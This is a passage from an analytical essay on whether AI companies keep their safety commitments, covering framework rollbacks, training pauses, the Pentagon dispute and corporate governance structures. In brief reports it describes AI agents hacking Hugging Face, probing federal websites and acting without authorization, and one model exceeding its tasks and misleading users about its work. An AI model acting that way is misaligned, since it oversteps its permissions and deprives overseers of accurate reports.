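| Publish a safety framework | Low | The large American signatories did; Z.ai did not |
| Add Anthropic's third level of safeguards | Moderate | Anthropic did, after narrowing one requirement |
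| Secure weights against theft by states | High | Anthropic turned it into a recommendation |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Potentially very high | Four companies weakened or voided it |

The pattern broadly fits an explanation based on incentives, since the most expensive promises fared worst at all four competing companies. In a smaller example, Anthropic narrowed its security requirement in May 2025, the same month it introduced its third level of safeguards, so that it no longer had to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that the dangers in question involved large numbers of users getting hold of unguarded models, and that few employees were capable of stealing one.

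But companies also broke some promises that were easy to keep, as the missing rewards and frameworks show. They did not abandon every burdensome commitment, either. Anthropic built filters to block help with biological weapons, though by its own account the cost was reasonable. In the same week that it gave up the duty to pause, it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon.

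Companies also choose which promises to make, which affects how often they keep them. Anthropic now sets itself public goals that it describes as "ambitious, yet achievable". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. The work may well be valuable, but a company that picks goals it expects to reach will have a good record of reaching them, whatever its values.

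### Bad design or high cost?

The main alternative to the self-interest account is that companies wrote their early promises badly and corrected them as they learned. Some of this was inevitable, since nobody had written such policies before. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished one set of tests three days late and found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. It changed the interval to six months, which cost less but may also have improved the testing.

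If companies are only correcting mistakes, some corrections should make promises more demanding. The change logs that Anthropic publishes show both kinds.

| | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; AI that can copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
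| March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | No duty to guard against sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Regular Risk Reports; outside review in some cases |
| April 2026 | | An outside trust can request reviews and must approve the reviewers |

Anthropic's record includes stricter commitments as well as retreats. But the demanding changes of 2024 and 2025 applied to models that did not exist yet, so they put little burden on the company when it made them. By the time such models were close, Anthropic had turned much of what those changes would have required into advice for the industry. The additions that remain in force mostly concern reporting and oversight, which take staff time but don't stop the company from building anything. Self-interest would produce this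 pattern, but so would honest overconfidence about what a single company could manage.

Some of the stated reasons support the design explanation better than others. Vague thresholds are a real flaw, but they don't require dropping the duty to pause. Under the old policy, when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as though the model had, and it could have kept doing so. The argument about reckless rivals does explain the change, but it wasn't new to Anthropic, since the 2025 footnote describes the same problem. Anthropic may have learned since then that governments would not step in. That is a legitimate reason to change a plan, and it also means Anthropic would have had to give up more to keep its promise.

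Internal records could help separate the two accounts. The design explanation would gain support if staff had documented a flaw in the promise well before it became hard to keep, and had considered repairs that kept the duty to stop. It would lose support if the objections appeared only when a launch was at risk. Outsiders can also watch how companies respond when offered a better-designed promise that is just as hard to keep, such as one to pause if an independent body requires it. A company that objected only to the old design should be willing to accept the new one.

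Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Keeping that promise would mean giving up part of its lead, so it would be good evidence that the company is committed to its mission. At present, though, Anthropic itself decides whether it has such a lead, so it could avoid the delay by concluding that its rivals were close behind.

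## Have AI companies given up money or their lead for safety?

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each took precautions that slowed them down or lost them business, often without any promise that clearly required them. These decisions are the best evidence against the view that AI companies act only out of self-interest, but a decision is weak evidence if the company expected to gain from its caution. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the company gave up. A company that withholds a finished model from customers loses sales but can still use the model in its own research. If it delays training the model, it also risks its lead.

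### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic's new model in April 2026, Claude Mythos, had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #163* that an immediate general release would "likely break the internet and be chaos". Anthropic instead gave the model to cybersecurity companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers found the same flaws.

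Customers outside the programme went without the best model for about two months. On 9 June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. The lost sales are hard to estimate, but Anthropic's later results imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If a wide release of Mythos would have increased two months of that revenue by a tenth, waiting cost the company a little under $800 million.

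Amodei lists the Mythos delay among Anthropic's commercially costly acts. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on the list were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. For Mythos, those might have included the risk of lawsuits or a government ban, since a wave of attacks carried out with the model could have brought either just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Restraint also brought benefits. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #165* that Anthropic's relations with the White House were improving later in April, "thanks in part to Mythos". He also noted that unauthorised users from an online forum had got into the model. Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out, so Anthropic did not lose its lead by waiting. A selfish company with reasonable foresight would probably have held Mythos back too.

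### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for domestic mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February Anthropic refused to drop these limits, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

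Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different statutes. In August, a federal court in California threw out one of the designations. It found that the statute covered sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The judges held, by two votes to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November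 to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

Nine months later, the refusal was still hurting Anthropic and other businesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that federal contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption until Anthropic wins.

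The contract itself was worth about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the end of February. The ban on contractors could have cost far more, but it did not visibly slow the company's growth. By Mowshowitz's figures, the revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $19 billion at the end of February, before the ban, and to $30 billion by early April, growing roughly 45 per cent a month in both periods. Anthropic could not have known this in February, when it had to consider that large customers might drop Claude to protect their government work.

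A selfish company might still have refused, to keep its staff or to discourage further demands. The AI researcher Gary Marcus praised the two refusals, but he doubts that they make Anthropic very different from OpenAI. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, he pointed out that the Pentagon had used Claude to help choose targets before the dispute and continued to do so. He cited a *Washington Post* report that targeting software running on Claude had suggested hundreds of targets for a possible strike on Iran. Anthropic clearly had no general objection to military work. Its stand is therefore less noble than some admirers suppose, but also harder to explain by narrow self-interest, because Anthropic was willing to earn money from targeting and gave up that business over two uses it could have quietly allowed.

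### OpenAI pauses training and cancels a release

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models it intended to release, and the largest such run it had ever planned was still on hold. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. On 7 August it had also determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's Preparedness Framework calls "Critical", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

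OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune (2026) that they estimated the computing power used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, which is small for a company of this size. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. The delay to research probably cost more than either, although smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

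Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act, because its models had just attacked another company and more than 1,000 people in the industry had signed a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 25 September it paused training its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quoted OpenAI saying it expected to "hit pause" again.

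Anthropic had reacted to its own incidents in much the same way. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features, and each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. The two companies make rather different claims about their values but responded alike to similar accidents, which suggests that the accidents, and the attention they drew, had more to do with the pauses than the companies' values did.

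OpenAI's other possible example is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release as early as October. News of the decision broke on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, the model sometimes went beyond the task a user had set without asking permission, and it misled users more than GPT-6 did about what it had done. OpenAI gave up a real improvement, since the model wrote better and handled complicated jobs on its own, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* noted.

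But OpenAI lost fairly little by scrapping the release. It had released three GPT-6 models that month, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and it hoped to build later ones on the same base. By late October, Mowshowitz was waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra. The flaws would also have hurt paying customers, who have little use for an agent that misreports its work. And a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, so an ordinary software company would probably have made the same decision.

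### Anthropic delays its next model alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new models until it got better at detecting misuse.

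Anthropic also moved technical staff from the teams that build its models to work on security, alignment and monitoring. Dozens had already moved, and more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following them, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people is only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff, but probably a much larger share of those who know how to train a frontier model.

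A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's share prospectus and concluded that pacing was "not something they will do on their own". He expected the company to let in embedded evaluators but otherwise wait for the rest of the industry. In his reading, Anthropic was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to automate AI research. Anthropic then delayed on its own, without any agreement that others would do the same.

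The forecast was wrong, but it was a loose test, because Mowshowitz based it mainly on what Anthropic had told investors and did not say how long a delay would count as pacing. In the same list of conclusions, he wrote that the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which fits the later delay fairly well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written after the announcement, he still held the mixed view that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

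Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it put nearly half of that lead at risk. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR had estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it had made in twelve weeks the previous year.

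However, Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its research. According to Mathur, the company was still developing new algorithms, checking their safety before using them in training, and planning to move more of its research onto secure computers. The run that starts in January may therefore use better methods than a November run would have. If research during the delay made up for half of the lost progress, the delay would set Anthropic back three weeks.

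The lost revenue is harder to estimate. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future growth back by six weeks, and revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, revenue at any later date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay. For a quarter with revenue similar to the third quarter's, that is roughly $2.6 billion. The true figure is probably much lower, since Anthropic can keep improving and selling the models it has, but it could be higher if customers left for good. Anthropic could afford the loss either way. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

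Waiting was riskier for Anthropic because Google was still releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI, however, had lost time to its own pauses. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post of the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), estimated that OpenAI had slowed by about as much as Anthropic, and suggested that Chinese companies were falling behind. If so, Anthropic chose a time when waiting would lose it little ground. The same commenter argued that a company which trusts itself more than its rivals should go slower only as long as it doesn't fall behind them, so even a company with a strong mission might not pause for longer than six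 weeks.

Anthropic's new waiting period sets its research back by less than the length of the wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones, though it can use it for safety work during that time. Its researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new one would have made their work 10 per cent faster, each wait sets Anthropic back about a day and a half. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

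### Why did the shares go up?

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened that morning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45. The company's market value grew by $190 billion that day, to $1.42 trillion, according to a South Korean market report (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). These gains do not by themselves show that caution is profitable or that Anthropic gave up nothing.

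But other events may also have raised Anthropic's shares that day. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by 7.4 per cent although it had delayed nothing, and other AI shares rose too. The week before, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83, so bargain hunters may have been buying. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which investors could have taken as a sign of how capable its models were. If the delay reduced Anthropic's value by $20 billion and everything else raised it by $210 billion, the result would be the same $190 billion gain.

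Financial economists try to separate such effects by first measuring how a share normally moves with the market. Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks, far too short for a reliable estimate. Even a perfect estimate would combine the cost of the delay with the effect of whatever investors learned from the announcement. They might have decided that a company willing to wait must be confident of its lead, or that the next model must be very powerful if its weights need so much protection. The share price could then rise even if the delay reduced future profits.

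The share price also can't show why Anthropic waited, because its leaders made the decision before they saw how investors would react. The closing price would have been the same whether they expected the shares to fall and went ahead anyway or planned the delay to please the market. Telling these apart would require evidence of what they expected at the time, which might appear in board papers or internal messages. They did have some protection against a bad reaction, because the company had collected its $81 billion eleven days earlier.

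### Marketing, computing power or friendly rules?

Some critics see Anthropic's caution as marketing. In June, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* described the company's reputation for responsibility as "a market position, not a moral one". Anthropic had called that month for frontier companies to slow down together, and Marcus dismissed the call as "cost-free" and "perfectly timed for the IPO", according to The Executive Brief. He had a point about June, since Anthropic did not pause by itself. The criticism fits November less well, because Anthropic delayed a model then, after the sale of shares was over. Anthropic could also have used its prospectus to pitch its caution to investors, but Mowshowitz found it trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could.

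Anthropic may instead have been addressing its safety critics. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed. A company that relies on its reputation for care to recruit staff has a selfish reason to answer such critics.

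The pause may also have changed little about Anthropic's schedule. A second LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Computing power is scarce for Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy more at roughly $800 billion and thinks even this won't be enough. It was also setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and if those weren't ready, the run might have been delayed anyway. But none of this shows that Anthropic lacked chips in November, and a shortage would not explain why it took so many people off the teams that build its models. Falsely claiming to have paused would also be risky, since many employees would know the real schedule.

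Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, suspects a push for rules that favour incumbents. He argued that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei himself linked the delay to the proposed legislation by presenting Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. So the delay did help a lobbying campaign, but a company that sincerely wanted the rules for everyone's safety would have had the same reason to go first.

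### How large were the sacrifices?

The costs below are rough, and several rest on the assumptions given above.

| Decision | Cost to the company | Would narrow self-interest have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Perhaps $800 million in sales; no loss of lead | Yes |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth about 1% of annual revenue, and the risk of losing much more | Probably not |
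| OpenAI pauses training in August | Two weeks on its newest models, and longer on its largest run | Yes, after the breach |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably some weeks without a better model | Yes |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Three to six weeks of progress; at most a few billion dollars a quarter, unless customers leave for good | Only partly |

The Pentagon dispute is the hardest case to explain by narrow self-interest. The government's threat was immediate and came from a customer that could drive other customers away, while the selfish benefits of refusing were distant and uncertain. Epley and Dunning's work suggests that self-interest should be strongest in that situation. The November delay is a weaker counterexample. No accident forced it and no rival had agreed to match it, but Anthropic could expect some goodwill from researchers and lawmakers.

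Even a real sacrifice may show only a little concern for other people. Under the formula for keeping promises, *C* < *B* + *wD*, accepting a cost shows only that *w*, the weight given to other people's losses, is greater than (*C* − *B*)/*D*. If the six-week delay cost Anthropic $1 billion more than the company gained from it, and the company expected it to spare the public $100 billion of harm, any *w* above 0.01 would have been enough. Anthropic could therefore have made the same choice while valuing a stranger's loss at barely more than a hundredth of its own. A longer delay that cost the company its place at the frontier would show much more concern, but neither company has yet accepted one.

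## Can a company's legal structure hold it to its mission?

Leaders who accept a costly delay today may leave or change their minds as pressure grows. Founders who foresee this can try to bind the company with a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because the company cannot break it or would lose too much by doing so. One way is to give power over the company to people who do not profit from it.

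Suppose a delay would cost shareholders *C* and spare the public harm of *D*. A director who owns a share *h* of the company and gives weight *w* to the public's losses will favour the delay when

*hC* < *wD*.

If the delay costs $1 billion, a director with 2 per cent of the shares loses $20 million, while a director with no shares loses nothing. Even slight concern for the public is therefore enough for a director without shares to support the delay, but such a director also loses nothing by being careless or wrong. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call people with this kind of power "guardians" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They know of only three companies that have combined guardians with investors whose interests could clash sharply with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

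### OpenAI's board against its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit founded to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors. Donations were too small, so in 2019 the board moved the business into a for-profit company that could take $1 billion from Microsoft. Investors and staff could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors, who apparently owned little or no equity, kept full control.

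In November 2023, four of the six directors used that control to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter cite press reports suggesting that the directors also thought he was selling products too hastily.

| November 2023 | What the board did | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | Dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive | Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned; Microsoft pressed in private for Altman's return |
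| 19th | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider | Microsoft said Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI team |
| 20th | | About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned |
| 22nd | Reinstated Altman; every director but Adam D'Angelo agreed to step down | Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings |

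No court overturned the board's decision, and the investors had no vote to overturn it. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the for-profit company and had learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. But the board could not make anyone work for it, and without its staff OpenAI was worth little. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the employees also held valuable equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Resigning together would normally have been expensive, since those who left would have needed new jobs and might have made their own shares worthless. Microsoft's offer lowered that cost and so made their threat to resign believable.

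The threat also gave a director who cared only about safety a good reason to give in. One director had told a senior manager that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. But if nine in ten employees had left, they would have built the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. The directors owned no shares, which removed the temptation of money but did not help them keep the staff.

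A rival explanation is that the board lost because it handled the dismissal badly. It gave few details in public, surprised its largest investor and went through three chief executives in five days. It also had not secured its own allies' support. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part, and Murati signed it too. There were also personal tensions, including a clash between Altman and the director Helen Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. A board that explained its reasons and had a successor ready might have won if the process was to blame, but it would have lost anyway if the staff's equity and Microsoft's offer were decisive.

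One episode can't show which of these explanations matters more, and both probably contributed. Some of the board's complaints might have persuaded employees if it had aired them, such as that it learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. But more preparation would also have given Altman more time to organise. Directors dismiss a chief executive perhaps once in their lives, so they will usually be less practised at such a fight than the people they are trying to control. Poor process may therefore be a predictable weakness of this kind of board.

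### What survived the 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have given up control and become a large shareholder. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI ending its profit cap. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California had to approve changes to the nonprofit, and they insisted that it stay in control.

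OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and appoints all its directors. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in a year with two thirds of their votes, but the Foundation can choose the replacements. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

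These powers are wide, but all except one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected the current board, though it still includes D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him. The Foundation's directors also decide how to give away its money, which gives them a reason to want profits, one that Anthropic's trustees lack.

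OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 because two attorneys general could withhold their approval, though the company's leaders had been ready to give it up. The commitment therefore depends on how closely the attorneys general watch, and Fried and Reiter doubt that they will always have the will, the means or the political clout to enforce it. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes its shares hard to sell, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to loosen the terms.

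### What the law permits and what it requires

Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the purpose in its charter. Neither the statute nor any court has specified how much weight each should have. According to Fried and Reiter, directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth. By the same reasoning, they could give it nearly all the weight.

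Directors satisfy the law if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest and made a decision that at least one person of sound judgment would approve. Members of the public cannot sue them for neglecting the company's purpose, because directors owe their duties only to the company and its shareholders. So the law lets directors choose almost any *w* in the formula above, and it protects them when they sacrifice profit but almost never requires them to do so.

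OpenAI's charter is stricter. On questions of safety and security, its directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' returns, which removes *C* from the calculation. The attorneys general apparently demanded this clause too. On paper, directors must accept any loss of profit that the mission requires, but someone still has to decide which questions concern safety and what the mission requires. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director who believes humanity will benefit if OpenAI leads can obey the clause and still vote for a fast release.

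Anthropic's charter has no such clause. Willison (2026) found in the company's Delaware filings that its stated purpose was at first to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings are broad enough to fit almost any business plan, so Anthropic's commitment depends mainly on who chooses the directors.

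### Anthropic's Trust

In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by three of the lawyers who designed it (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), calls it a "modest experiment". Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and pick their successors after consulting the company. The Trust holds special Class T shares, which entitled it to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first and a majority later.

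The Trust was slow to use this power. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board. Two months earlier, Anthropic had raised $30 billion in a single round, five times the total fundraising that entitled the Trust to a majority. Fried and Reiter list four directors as the Trust's in April, including Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Without her vote, the Trust's other three directors are a minority on the seven-member board.

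The trustees can remove the directors they elect, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The Trust also does not have to put safety first, because its purpose mirrors the company's and includes shareholders' profits. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. By January 2026 there were three trustees, none of them an AI researcher, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

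Under the 2023 rules, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this rule a "failsafe" that protects stockholders, while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The required majority was to grow over time, but Anthropic did not publish the figure.

### Lessons from an ice cream company

Fried and Reiter think the kill switch is the best feature of Anthropic's design, a view they base largely on the case of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine independent directors chose their own successors. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever ran its finances and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board, its objection in 2008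 persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they objected to sales in the occupied territories. The decision hurt investors. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short time, though it had also just reported disappointing results. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

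Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board endangered the investors' money, Altman stayed, and several researchers known for caution later left to start rival companies. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs money and staff. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can remove them and no bonus scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity. A kill switch should make guardians more careful. Fried told Gioino that such guardians can push a company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

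The two failures may instead show that these guardians had too little power. Ben & Jerry's directors could block a licence but could not stop Unilever from handing over the business. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff. Guardians with more power might have got what they wanted, which would have been worse for investors and possibly better for the mission. Three companies are too few to settle this, and a political dispute over ice cream is a poor guide to decisions about a catastrophe. (Fried was also an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

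A kill switch also weakens guardians when their decisions would cost investors the most. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really at risk. But the danger will often be uncertain until after the decision, and investors who stand to lose billions have a reason to believe that the guardians are exaggerating it.

Foundations control other large companies without much trouble, but their missions rarely conflict with profit. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey exists to fund a school from Hershey's earnings, and the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk also depends on the company's dividends. The clothing company Patagonia has a mission that can be expensive, but it has no outside investors. The founders of new AI companies do not seem eager to give guardians control of a company that has both outside investors and a potentially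 expensive mission. According to Gioino, neither Sutskever nor Murati did so at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

### The founders' share

Anthropic changed the balance of power again before it sold shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five share classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
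|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The seven founders together | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
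| E | Employees who are not founders | Only on certain special matters | No |

The founders vote their single Class F share by majority, so any four of them can decide how to use it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The public cannot outvote them, no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual rule that an independent committee nominates directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

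Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, NDTV Profit reports. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" and noted that Anthropic does not promise to achieve that purpose.

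Companies put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these are weak evidence that Anthropic plans to give up profit. They do reduce the legal risk of doing so, because shareholders who have read them can hardly claim that a sacrifice misled them. The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors may have expected such sacrifices to be rare or small. When Anthropic delayed its next model eleven days later, shareholders who disliked the decision could not replace the people who made it.

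The new shares also affect who can overrule the Trust. In May, Fried and Reiter could still describe the kill switch as belonging to investors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' influence comes from Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This probably gives more influence to employees who care about more than their own wealth. But they also work for the founders, and many will own shares of their own.

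The Los Angeles Times discusses what would happen if the trustees came to think that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. The Trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei if all four agreed. The founders could not remove those directors in an ordinary shareholder vote, but they could overrule the Trust with enough employees behind them. The employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The trustees would therefore need the support of much of the staff or some of the founders. Anthropic's general counsel told investors in 2023 that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. That may reassure investors, but it suggests that the Trust would struggle to remove a popular chief executive.

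Founder control protects Anthropic from investors who want faster growth, hostile bidders and shareholder campaigns against a delay, but it does not make the founders choose safety. Together they own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each therefore has an *h* of about 0.014, so a delay that cost Anthropic $1 billion would cost each founder about $14 million, a trivial share of a fortune of about $20 billion. A decision that halved Anthropic's value would cost each of them about $10 billion. Because they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, most of that loss would fall on the causes they support, though they might mind that too.

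The founders' share lapses about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three. The Trust could then act much more freely. Mowshowitz expects the lapse to come well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world, so the founders will probably still be in control when the company makes the decisions it created the Trust for.

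## How do incentives act on people who sincerely care about safety?

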